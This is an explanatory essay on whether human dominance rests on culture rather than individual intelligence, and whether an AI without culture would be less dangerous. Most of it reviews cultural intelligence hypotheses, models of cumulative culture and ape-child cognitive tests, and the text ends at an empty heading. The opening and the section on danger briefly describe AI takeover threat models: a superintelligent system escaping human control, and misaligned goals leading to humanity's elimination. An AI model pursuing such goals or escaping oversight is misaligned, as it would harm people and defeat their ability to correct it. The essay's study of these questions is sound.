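# Whether general intelligence depends on social learning and culture, and whether a solitary AI would be less dangerous

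## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) start by comparing species. Humans decide what happens to the other apes because humans are more intelligent, so machines that become more intelligent than humans may come to decide what happens to humans. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) traces human dominance to abilities that other animals' brains lack. He argues that people's fate would depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence, as gorillas' fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem", according to Information Matters. Other writers use chimpanzees in the comparison, as in the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

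The comparison depends on the claim that humans became powerful because they are individually clever. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which challenges the value of general intelligence, describes a strong version of this common view, in which general intelligence is the most powerful adaptation evolution has produced and explains why humans dominate.

Some writers think this gets human history wrong. On their view people owe their power mostly to what they learn from one another, and a machine with nobody to learn from would miss out on that however clever it was. The argument has three steps:

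1. Humans dominate other species because of their culture more than because of their individual intelligence.
2. A solitary AI has no culture.
3. So a solitary AI is less dangerous than its intelligence suggests.

The philosopher Neil Levy defends a version of this view in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). Vinding criticizes the ape comparison on related grounds in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), pointing out that the great leap in human abilities came long after the human and chimpanzee lines split.

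The conclusion is only that a solitary AI would be less dangerous than someone would guess from its intelligence alone. It might still be very dangerous. The reasoning also has a gap, because the premise about humans concerns how one species became powerful, and a machine might become powerful some other way. Nearly every important word in the argument has several meanings, so the argument can look sound even though a word changes meaning partway through.

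### Learning from others and learning alone

Individual learning, which much of the literature calls "asocial", is learning by one's own trial, observation and reasoning. Social learning is learning from the behaviour, products or words of others. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a toddler with a new toy. The toddler may learn individually, by poking the toy to see what happens or daydreaming about what it could be for, or socially, by copying another child or following a parent's instructions. Individual learning has long been the normal case in research on artificial learners, which *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes as agents that interact with an environment and update their internal representations from experience.

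*Predator or provider?* quotes a standard definition of social learning from animal research, which includes learning made easier by another individual's products as well as learning from the individual directly. By this definition, a young ape that picks up a discarded tool and works out its use is learning socially even if it is alone, and so is a person reading a book. *Learning from others is good, with others is better* uses the term more narrowly, for information that passes between members of a social group, and gives memorising events from a history book as an example of learning alone.

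The choice between the two definitions matters little for children and apes, but it matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from the human record: the text, code, images and data that people have left. Their training is social learning on a huge scale under the wide definition, but looks more like studying alone under the narrow one. The wide definition seems better for judging the three-step argument, because that argument depends on whether a mind had to find things out for itself, and the reader of a history book did not. The narrow definition does pick out a real difference, though, because someone learning from a book has no teacher to notice a misunderstanding.

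Social learning takes several forms. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* distinguishes imitation, in which the learner copies the actions it sees, from emulation, in which it sees only the result of the actions and tries to reproduce it. If someone opens a jar by tapping the lid twice and then twisting, an imitator also taps twice and twists, while an emulator gets the jar open, perhaps without tapping. The difference is important in experiments that compare apes with children.

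According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, evolutionary biologists usually define teaching by its effect: a knowledgeable individual changes its behaviour in front of a naive one, to its own disadvantage or at least without immediate benefit, and the naive one learns more easily as a result. Many psychologists add that the teacher must intend to help. The difference matters when classifying the behaviour of meerkats. Adults first give their pups scorpions without stings, then scorpions with the sting intact once the pups are more competent. Whiten and Rutz (2025) call this a classic example in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. It is teaching by the biologists' definition, but we would need to know whether the adults intend to help before we could call it teaching by the psychologists' definition.

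### Culture and cumulative culture

Culture is the knowledge, skills and norms that a group passes on by social learning. It need not be useful. Whiten and Rutz describe one group of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary in which most members took up the habit of leaving a stem of grass in one ear.

Much social learning never becomes culture. For example, an animal may learn from another where to find food that will be gone tomorrow. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022) therefore define culture as requiring repeated social learning that spreads a behaviour across a group or down the generations. They apply this definition to animals, humans and machines, so it does not rule out culture among AI systems.

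Cumulative culture is culture that builds up over generations until it holds more than any one individual could have invented. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, give four conditions for it. They require that (1) someone changes a behaviour, typically through individual learning, (2) others acquire the change by social learning, (3) the change improves performance, and (4) the cycle repeats, producing successive improvements. Researchers often compare this to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction.

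Two of Mesoudi and Thornton's examples show social learning without cumulative improvement. Meerkat pups can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat then improves on the practice. Fashions in first names keep changing, but the new names are no better than the old ones. They also cite a cumulative case, the four-colour problem in mathematics, where each partial solution built on the one before.

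The four conditions are weaker than the full definition because they do not require the result to be beyond any individual's powers. Bighorn sheep may meet the four conditions but not the full definition. When people moved some herds to unfamiliar country, the sheep did not migrate at first. Whiten and Rutz report that over decades, later generations got steadily better at following the fresh spring grass uphill. That looks like a ratchet, but it is harder to say whether one long-lived, observant sheep could have worked out the whole route.

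How much can build up depends partly on transmission fidelity, the chance that a learner copies a skill correctly. Fidelity can be very high even in animals. Whiten and Rutz cite an estimate above 99.9 percent for house finch song. The ratchet also depends on individual learning, since someone has to come up with each improvement. This is why the first step of the argument includes the words "more than" and doesn't credit culture alone.

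### General intelligence and g

General intelligence is one mind's ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) stress reasoning and flexible behaviour, and give the digging wasp as an example of behaviour without general intelligence. The wasp follows an elaborate routine to measure a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. If something interrupts the routine, the wasp has to start it again. An animal with general intelligence could pick up where it left off, or try something else.

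For machines, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* proposes a similar standard, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't specify where the ability comes from, which makes it hard to contrast intelligence with culture. If a person can treat an infection because medical schools exist, it is unclear whether to credit the person's intelligence or the group's culture. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems independently of what one already knows, from crystallised intelligence, the ability to use knowledge and experience. The claim that culture matters more than intelligence makes most sense if "intelligence" means something close to the fluid kind. Levy uses the word in roughly this way, to mean the problem-solving powers people have because of their clever brains.

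The letter g stands for something narrower. People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others, so someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at puzzles with shapes. The statistical factor behind this tendency is g, which according to Burkart and colleagues typically accounts for around 40 percent of the variation in people's test performance. They take g in humans to be a reasonable estimate of general intelligence. Others object to using g this way. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction from which one cannot infer how minds work or evolved. Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*, argues that Burkart and colleagues' article uses "general intelligence" in several senses that are not equivalent.

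For questions about AI, the broad ability matters more than g. Because g describes how scores vary across many test-takers, it is of very little use in judging what a single unusual machine could do.

### What "necessary" could mean

Suppose someone says that social learning is necessary for general intelligence. There are at least four things this could mean.

- **For intelligence to evolve.** Species became intelligent because their ancestors learned from one another. This is the core of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the claim that social learning explains why some species, above all humans, are intelligent. An article in Scientific American puts it as a rule of thumb: by and large, the intelligent animals are the cultural ones.
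- **For intelligence to develop in one individual.** A child who grew up without other people would not become intelligent. The same Scientific American article makes this claim as well, warning that without strong social input a potential wunderkind will end up "a bungling bumpkin".
- **For what a group achieves.** Each member may be intelligent already, but no member alone could build a power station. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) uses the term collective intelligence for a group's ability to achieve more through cooperation than an individual could.
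- **For any possible mind.** Nothing could be generally intelligent without social learning, whatever its body and however it came about.

These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Even if a species evolved large brains because its ancestors copied one another, a member that grew up alone might still be clever. Or social learning might have had little to do with how the brain evolved, yet be essential for supplying it with knowledge and skills.

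The three-step argument begins from the claim about groups, but its conclusion is about machines, so it needs something closer to the claim about any possible mind. A weaker claim would probably do, for example that the kinds of AI people are likely to build could not match human society without a culture of their own, but it would still have to cover minds other than human ones. The biologist Kay Holekamp and the computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen make this point in a commentary printed with the article by Burkart and colleagues. They argue that a good theory of how general intelligence evolves should account for every species that has it and predict the conditions under which people could build machines that have it. They think the cultural intelligence hypothesis does neither.

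### What "solitary" could mean

An AI can be solitary in four ways. It may lack human data, having learned nothing from the human record. It may lack peers, meaning people or other AI systems with which it can exchange what it learns. It may lack social skills, such as working out what others believe, cooperating with them or deceiving them. Or it may lack social motives, such as a desire for approval or status, or concern for others. Social skills and motives don't always occur together in people either. A good con artist, for example, has strong social skills but little concern for others.

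The term "solitary AI" can cover very different systems. It could mean a chess program that starts from the rules and learns by self-play. In self-play, a system trains by playing against itself or setting itself tasks, without human examples. The term could also mean a chatbot that learned from the human record but now runs alone on one computer, with no user and no other AI to talk to.

| | Chess program | Chatbot running alone |
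| --- | --- | --- |
| Human data | None beyond the rules | A great deal |
| Peers | None, unless copies of itself count | None |
| Social skills | None | Some: it can explain and persuade |
| Social motives | None | Open to dispute |

The chess program and the chatbot are both solitary in some sense, but only the chess program comes close to having no culture, and even then, people made up the rules of chess and handed them down. The chatbot has absorbed much of the content of human culture, but it has no place in the process by which culture grows, where others test its ideas and it takes up theirs. So the premise that a solitary AI has no culture is nearly true of the chess program and at best half true of the chatbot. Establishing the premise for a machine without human data doesn't justify applying the conclusion to a machine without peers.

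### What "dangerous" could mean

How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do and what it is disposed to do. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality, sorts the risks of superintelligence similarly. The control problem is whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than they are, and the alignment problem is whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, finds two corresponding arguments among pessimists. In fourteen of the chains of reasoning it identifies, from twelve speakers, misaligned goals lead to the elimination of humanity. In another six, from four speakers, the gap in intelligence leads to a loss of control.

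The argument from culture gives a reason to doubt that high intelligence brings great power, but it doesn't address what goals a system would have. What a system can do also depends on more than its intelligence. Levy concedes in a note that a machine of quite modest intelligence could be very dangerous if it had access to the right equipment, and asks readers to imagine their fate in the hands of a toddler.

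An argument that works for a machine about as clever as a person may fail for a far cleverer one, which might be able to invent alone what took humans generations to develop. Writers on AI call the transition from about human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff", and they disagree about how fast it would be.

Disposition is relevant mainly to the fourth kind of solitude, the absence of social motives. A machine without social motives would have no desire for status and no grudges, but it would also have no sympathy, so we can't tell from this absence alone whether people would be safer with it.

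## The cultural intelligence hypothesis and its three versions

Researchers use the name "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for more than one theory. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues trace the name to Andrew Whiten and the primatologist Carel van Schaik, who argued that culture may have driven the growth of brains in the non-human great apes. A team that included the psychologist Michael Tomasello then used the same name for a claim about human children. Muthukrishna and colleagues build on both but gave their own version a new name. It concerns brain size in animals generally and the human brain in particular.

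All three differ from the older social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates needed large brains to keep track of other group members and to cooperate with them or outwit them. In the cultural versions, the main benefit of living with others is learning what they know, including things unrelated to social life, such as where to find water or how to make a poisonous plant safe to eat.

### Children equipped to absorb a culture

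Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the extra tissue must have brought a benefit that outweighed the energy it used. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) argue against what they call the general intelligence hypothesis, which is that a bigger brain does everything better, including remembering, learning and planning. On their account, humans evolved a particular set of social skills that appear early in childhood: social learning, communication and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. They argue that most of the other things human adults can do and apes can't come from what children absorb by using these skills.

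Children first learn a language by interacting with people who speak it, then learn how to get food or make a living by joining in with experts, and in many societies learn writing and arithmetic at school. An adult who can do long division had written numerals and a teacher, and need not have been born with a better sense of quantity than a chimpanzee. Herrmann and colleagues accept that a child growing up outside any human culture would therefore develop few distinctively human skills.

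This version predicts that at some age, before schooling and writing have much influence, children should do about as well as apes on problems about space, quantity and causes, but much better on social problems. If humans instead had better all-purpose brains, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on both kinds of problem. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans, and found roughly what this version predicts.

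The claim is about one species. It would survive the discovery that culture does nothing for the intelligence of orangutans or crows.

### Any species with chances to learn socially

That discovery would refute van Schaik and Burkart's (2011) version, in *Social learning and evolution*, because their version covers every species that learns socially. It has two parts, one about what happens within a lifetime and one about evolution.

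The first part assumes that learning from others is more efficient than exploring alone. If so, animals with the opportunity should pick up routine skills faster by social learning, and should learn some vital skills only that way. An animal with more chances to learn from others should therefore end up with more skills, even if its genes are no different. Apes in populations where the young have many such chances should know more than apes elsewhere, and apes raised without company should know less. Van Schaik and Burkart cite comparisons of wild populations and experiments on social deprivation as evidence. Whiten and van Schaik had already summarized the idea as "culture makes you smart" in *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007).

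The evolutionary part of the hypothesis is that species whose members often have opportunities to learn from others should more readily evolve high intelligence. Many theories describe a benefit of intelligence, such as finding hidden food. Van Schaik and Burkart aim to add the conditions under which a species can gain that benefit. A large brain needs a lot of energy from birth, and a young animal that had to discover everything alone might never benefit enough from its brain to make up for that energy.

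"Intelligence" here includes the ability to solve problems without help, so the hypothesis needs a link between learning from others and learning alone. *The Ecology of Social Learning in Animals and its Link with Intelligence* states that the hypothesis assumes selection for social learning automatically improves individual learning too. If that is right, members of highly cultural species should do well on new problems even when tested alone. A highly cultural ape species that did very badly on such tests would be strong evidence against van Schaik and Burkart's version of the hypothesis, but not against Herrmann and colleagues' version.

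### Brains that store what others know

In their cultural brain hypothesis, Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that brains evolved to acquire, store and manage knowledge that helps an animal survive and breed. Animals can get this knowledge alone or from others, and species differ in how much they rely on each. Their cumulative cultural brain hypothesis adds a feedback loop that starts only under narrow conditions. As knowledge builds up in a group, it becomes more worthwhile to have a larger brain and to be better at learning from others, and these changes let still more knowledge build up. They think this may explain why brains in the human lineage more than tripled in size within a few million years. They treat the two hypotheses as separate, so either could be true without the other.

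To see whether the reasoning holds together, they built a computer simulation of evolving populations. It begins with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual inherits four traits from a single parent, with occasional mutations: its brain size, its tendency to learn socially rather than alone, its tendency to learn from elders other than its parent, and its ability to pick out the elders who know most. Knowledge is a single number that can never exceed brain size. Nobody inherits it, so every generation has to learn it again. Each generation goes through four stages:

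1. Birth. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, and within a group the individuals who know more tend to have more offspring.
2. Learning. A newborn learns either from its parent or alone. In a second round, which stands for a longer childhood, it may learn alone again, learn from another elder, or learn nothing. It keeps the new result only if that is better than the old one.
3. Migration. One individual in ten moves to another group.
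4. Survival. Each individual lives or dies, depending on its brain size and its knowledge.

An individual with an empty brain has a chance of dying at the last stage that rises with the square of the brain's size. The chance is 1 percent at size 10, 25 percent at size 50 and 100 percent at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, so a large brain helps only if its owner can fill it. This is especially hard for social learners, because a mutant with a larger brain than its parent can't get enough knowledge from the parent to fill the extra space, while a mutant that learns alone can use the space at once.

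Four parameters describe the species and its surroundings, and Muthukrishna and colleagues varied them from run to run.

| Parameter | What it sets | Values tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission fidelity (τ) | The average share of a model's knowledge that a social learner ends up with | 0.75 to 1 |
| Efficiency of individual learning (ζ) | The average share of its own brain that a lone learner fills | 0.1 to 0.9 |
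| Richness of the environment (λ) | How much knowledge reduces the risk of death | 0 to 2 |
| Reproductive skew (φ) | How strongly extra knowledge turns into extra offspring | 0 to 1 |

For example, an individual with a brain of size 50 and an individual learning efficiency of 0.5 will learn 25 units on average by itself. If transmission fidelity is 0.9 and its parent knows only 20 units, it will get about 18 by copying, so it would do better alone. If the parent knows 40, copying gives it about 36. Copying is therefore better only when somebody already knows a lot, and early on somebody has to find things out alone. Results also vary randomly around these averages, so a learner occasionally ends up knowing more than the individual it copied. If others in the next generation copy that learner, the improvement spreads, so a group made up mostly of copiers can make progress.

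Each run lasted 200,000 generations, about as many as have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain would have less than a one in a thousand chance of learning the group's average knowledge on their own.

Cumulative culture appeared only under a narrow range of parameter settings, and transmission fidelity mattered most. In populations that began with everyone learning socially, fidelity above about 0.85 was enough under many settings of the other parameters. In populations that began with lone learners, which is more realistic, fidelity had to be close to perfect. Muthukrishna and colleagues admit that they biased the model against social learning, since an individual who tries to learn socially can miss the second round of learning, so the real threshold may be lower.

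Ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, because otherwise they produced little worth copying, but if they were too good, copying never became common. Knowledge had to bring enough benefit in the environment to sustain large brains. Reproductive skew had to be low but not zero, and values around 0.01 worked best. When skew was high, individuals who knew more had far more offspring, and at the start the quickest way to know more was to have a big brain and learn alone. Populations then lost the variation in social learning that they needed to switch to it later, and many of them died out.

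The simulation also makes predictions about species that never reach this stage. Among simulated species that learned mostly from others, brain size had a correlation of 0.72 with group size and 0.72 with the amount of social learning. Among those that learned mostly alone, the correlations were 0.42 and −0.23. If the hypothesis is right, brain size should correlate more strongly with group size in primates than in hoofed animals or carnivores, which do less social learning.

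Muthukrishna and colleagues assume in their simulation that bigger brains are better at individual learning, whatever made them grow. The simulated social learners do become more capable on their own, but that assumption builds the result into the model, which limits what anyone can conclude from it.

Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, got a similar feedback loop from a different model. Their simulated individuals start with no capacity to remember learned skills. They hunt together, then compete over how to divide the catch. They can learn skills that make the group's hunting more productive and tricks for getting a bigger share. Runaway growth was more likely when a culture contained both kinds of skill. The two models make it more credible that the loop could work, but they can't show that it happened in human evolution. Several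 other feedback loops, including competition for status and choosiness about mates, could also have enlarged the brain.

### How accurate copying has to be

Tomasello had argued since the 1990s that human culture accumulates because people copy accurately, through imitation, teaching and language. Some simple arithmetic shows why accuracy could matter so much. Suppose a skill passes down a line of learners, each of whom copies the one before and gets it right with probability p. The inventor has the skill for certain, the next learner has it with probability p, the one after that with probability p², and so on. The expected number of people who ever have the skill is

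1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

The chain is 10 people long on average when p is 90 percent, 20 when p is 95 percent, and 100 when p is 99 percent. Halving the error rate doubles the expected life of the skill, which gives people twice as long to improve it or combine it with something else.

The comparison of 90 and 95 percent appears in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an online essay about how fast AI might advance. The essay credits the underlying result to experiments by Lewis and Laland, but *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) reports a computer simulation, and its main text doesn't contain the example. It does contain a related claim, that the time a skill lasts in a population rises exponentially with fidelity, which Lewis and Laland credit to earlier work by Magnus Enquist and colleagues and confirm with their own analysis.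 The formula for a single chain follows from a simpler case in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010). If everyone learns from one person, the share of the population with the skill is multiplied by p every generation, and adding up those shares gives 1/(1 − p).

Lewis and Laland's own simulation starts one step later. It follows a group's whole stock of skills through 5,000 events. At each event the group invents a new basic skill, combines two skills it has, modifies one, or loses one. The rate of loss stands in for fidelity, on the reasoning that badly copied skills soon disappear. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and accumulation rose sharply when that share fell from 50 to 40 percent. The loss rate alone explained 75 percent of the variation in how cumulative a culture became. The rate of combination explained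 30 percent, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect.

Part of this is unsurprising, since a group that loses skills more often than it gains them can't build up many. To address this, Lewis and Laland ran a second set of simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. The finding about invention is weaker than it looks, because the simulation has only ten basic skills to discover and nobody in it can create something complex from scratch, so a lone genius could not have made a difference.

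A single chain also leaves out the fact that most learners have more than one person to learn from. A chain with any errors eventually breaks, however high p is, but Enquist and colleagues show that a skill can persist indefinitely if each learner has n people to learn from and p × n is greater than 1. With two people to learn from, a fidelity just over 50 percent is enough. With ten, a fidelity of about 23 percent will keep the skill in nine-tenths of the population. So a species can make up for inaccurate copying if each learner has enough others to copy, and a skill is in most danger where the young learn only from their mothers.

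Nobody knows the real values of p. Lewis and Laland note that there were no data on typical fidelity for different species or different kinds of social learning. Enquist and colleagues put the error rate for birdsong at 15 to 25 percent per generation, whereas Whiten and Rutz cite an estimate of under 0.1 percent for house finches. Even in humans, Enquist and colleagues think a fidelity of 90 percent from a single model is rare.

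Some researchers also doubt that exact copying keeps traditions alive. Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, reviewed experiments in which each animal in a chain learns from the one before, and concluded that imitation is not faithful enough to keep a behaviour stable across generations. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that precise copying is fragile when conditions vary. If this year's nuts are harder than last year's, an exact copy of last year's blow will not crack them. A learner who gets the general idea from others and works out the rest by trial and error may acquire a more reliable version of the skill. On this view, high fidelity depends partly on individual learning.

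### Copying as a substitute for thinking

The main theoretical objection comes from one of the hypothesis's founders. In *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, a commentary on the article by Burkart and colleagues, Whiten (2017) welcomes the idea that culture encourages general intelligence but sees a paradox. Other researchers have often suggested that social learning reduces an animal's need to think and explore for itself. A young chimpanzee that can copy how its mother cracks nuts doesn't have to work out how to do it. If copying is that useful, evolution might produce animals that are excellent at copying but mediocre at solving problems. Whiten asks for a clearer account of when culture selects for general intelligence and when it takes its place.

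A second difficulty, known as Rogers' paradox after the anthropologist Alan Rogers, concerns whole populations. Suppose individual learners always find the right behaviour for current conditions. This behaviour yields 10 units of food, but finding it uses up 3, leaving them with 7. Copiers use up nothing, but they also get nothing if conditions have changed and the behaviour they copy is out of date. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has recently learned the behaviour individually, so copiers average more than 7 and become more common. As they spread, they increasingly copy one another, and more of what they copy is out of date. Once copying produces the right behaviour only 70 percent of the time, copiers also average 7 and stop spreading. The population now has many copiers, but its members are on average no better off than when there were none.

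So copying can spread through a species without helping it. But this result assumes that copiers choose whom to copy at random and never improve on what they learn. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, social learners can evolve the ability to choose the best-informed elders, and some accidentally improve on what they copy. Those improvements pass to the next generation, and average knowledge rises. This seems a good answer to Rogers' paradox.

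This only partly answers Whiten, because knowledge can grow in this way without anyone thinking harder. Muthukrishna and colleagues even speculate that when African forests thinned into savannah, social learning gave human ancestors a more efficient way than individual learning to get the knowledge that kept their large brains worth having. If so, copying did replace some thinking, and brains stayed large because there was so much to store. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) report a result that makes Whiten's worry more pressing in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*. They held a computer tournament between learning strategies, and the winners relied almost entirely on copying, even when the environment changed fast.

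Defenders of van Schaik and Burkart's version have two replies. The first is that social and individual learning draw on the same abilities. A young ape learning to crack nuts has to pay attention, remember what it saw and keep practising, all of which would also help it with problems nobody has shown it how to solve. If Truskanov and Prat are right that copying works best with a good deal of trial and error, the overlap is probably large. The second reply is that learned skills can be combined into new ones. In Lewis and Laland's main simulations, combining existing skills contributed more to culture than inventing new ones, and an animal that has learned twenty skills from others has more to combine than one that has discovered three alone.

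Both replies are plausible, but the first restates the assumption that Whiten questions, and the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues can't support it because they built in the same assumption. Herrmann and colleagues can mostly ignore the dispute, since they never claimed that culture made humans better at solving problems unaided. Van Schaik and Burkart's version depends heavily on how the dispute is resolved. The way to settle it is to test animals with richer and poorer social lives, each alone, on a problem that none of them has seen before.

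## Did intelligence evolve through social learning? Evidence from apes and other animals

Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) ran almost exactly this kind of test in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. They gave the same puzzles to orangutans of two species, one of which is more sociable in the wild. They modelled the puzzles on a set of tests that Herrmann and colleagues had built to compare apes with children. That earlier comparison is probably the best-known evidence for any version of the hypothesis, and it has drawn a lot of criticism.

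### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children from a German city. The children were two and a half years old and had been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, with an average age of 10.

The tests, called the Primate Cognition Test Battery, took each subject three to five hours over several days. Ten of the 16 tasks concern space, quantities or causes, and six concern other individuals. In many tasks, an experimenter hides a reward under one of two or three cups and the subject picks a cup. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. Lucky guesses raise the scores on most of the physical tasks but only a few of the social ones, so comparing species on the same task makes more sense than comparing scores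 across tasks.

| Task | What the subject has to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Space** | | | | |
| Spatial memory | Remember where the reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Find it after the tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Find it after the cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
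| **Quantities** | | | | |
| Relative numbers | Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | Pick the larger amount after one grows | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| **Causes** | | | | |
| Noise | Work out from a rattle which cup is full | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Work out from a bump where the reward is | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Get a distant reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
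| **Social learning** | Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| **Communication** | | | | |
| Comprehension | Use a person's hint to find the reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Show a person where the reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attention | Gesture where the person can see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| **Theory of mind** | | | | |
| Gaze following | Look where a person is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
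| Intentions | Tell what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent and orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. Herrmann and colleagues take this as strong support for their view that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, rather than brains that are simply better at everything.

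The social average depends heavily on the social learning task, which makes up a third of it despite having only three trials, and on which the apes did worst. Without that task, the children would average about 69 percent and the chimpanzees about 49, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. The scoring may also have been strict. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the same task to monkeys and counted a success only if the animal used the demonstrator's method. If the apes were scored the same way, an ape that got the reward out by its own method would have failed. The task would then show only that children imitate more than apes do, not that they learn more from others.

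Herrmann and colleagues themselves raise a rival explanation. Children also did better than apes at inferring what caused a rattle or a bump, so the special human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The researchers find it plausible that this ability evolved for understanding people and later spread to objects, but scores from a single age can't show which came first.

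The subjects' ages also make the physical result hard to interpret. A toddler who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at finding hidden food might well have a better all-purpose brain, or one that develops faster. Victoria Wobber and colleagues later found that children do develop faster than chimpanzees and bonobos. Testing older children would not settle the matter, because they have had years of teaching, which testing toddlers was meant to avoid.

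### Did the apes get a fair test?

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) compares this kind of research to early intelligence testing in the United States. In the 1920s, the psychologist Carl Brigham noticed that immigrants who had lived in the country longer got higher scores. The obvious explanation was that they knew English and American customs better. Brigham instead concluded that the newer immigrants came from less intelligent peoples, but he later withdrew this claim.

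Leavens and colleagues argue that comparisons of apes with children repeat the mistake. They examine nine such studies, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues, and find that the groups differed in much more than species. Researchers recruited the children mostly through advertisements but took whichever apes were available. They tested the apes in cages and with different procedures, and in nearly every study the apes were older than all of the children. Above all, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand things over, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions.

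Differences in procedure can matter a lot. In one of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-olds stayed where they were and pointed at a toy they couldn't reach, whereas every ape first went as close as it could to the food it wanted. The researchers concluded that only humans grasp a certain kind of shared understanding. But the toys were less than two metres from the children, and the food was six metres from the apes. When Leavens and colleagues put food about as close to 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been to the children, roughly half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

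Some of the criticism applies less to Herrmann and colleagues. Their children also sat behind a plastic window, so a barrier between subject and experimenter can't account for much of the difference. Discomfort or lack of interest can't either, because it should have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks as well, and the children were shyer than the apes. To explain the results, a difference in treatment would have to affect mainly the social tasks, and experience with human gestures fits that description very well.

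Apes raised by humans provide some evidence that upbringing matters. In an earlier experiment by Tomasello and colleagues, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Two of the eight apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings. When Leavens compared only these two with the children, they did about as well. But the comparison included only two animals and tested only whether they could follow a pointing gesture, so we can't conclude that a human upbringing would close the gap on the other social tasks.

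If it did close the gap, that would be evidence against Herrmann and colleagues' claim about specially human skills, but it would support van Schaik and Burkart's version of the hypothesis, which also covers apes.

### Monkeys and ravens

Other species' scores raise the question of what the battery measures. Schmitt and colleagues gave it to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons, which scored about as well overall as apes despite their smaller brains. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use, and on none of the social tasks.

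Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for ravens and gave it to eight of them, one of which soon stopped taking part. They tested the birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old. The birds' abilities were fully developed by four months, and they performed much like adult apes on everything except the spatial tasks. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, so ravens must have evolved many of these abilities independently.

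Monkeys, ravens and apes may really be about equally intelligent. But when apes get only 10 percent on a test, another species can hardly do worse, and with five baboons, only a very large difference would show up. Schmitt and colleagues note that the battery's designers were looking for specifically human skills, so it may miss both what other animals can do and how they differ. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them by hand, which gave the ravens an advantage that most of the apes lacked.

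Herrmann and colleagues had already mentioned a similar case, domestic dogs, which do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Few people would conclude from this that dogs have a richer culture than chimpanzees. Dogs have evolved to live with people, and a person takes part in every social task.

The finding that children copy a human demonstrator far more readily than apes do still looks solid, because the difference is too large for a few procedural flaws to explain easily. The battery is much weaker evidence about why they differ. It can't separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing, and it doesn't test whether animals that learn more from others are better at solving problems alone.

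### Do other animals have general intelligence?

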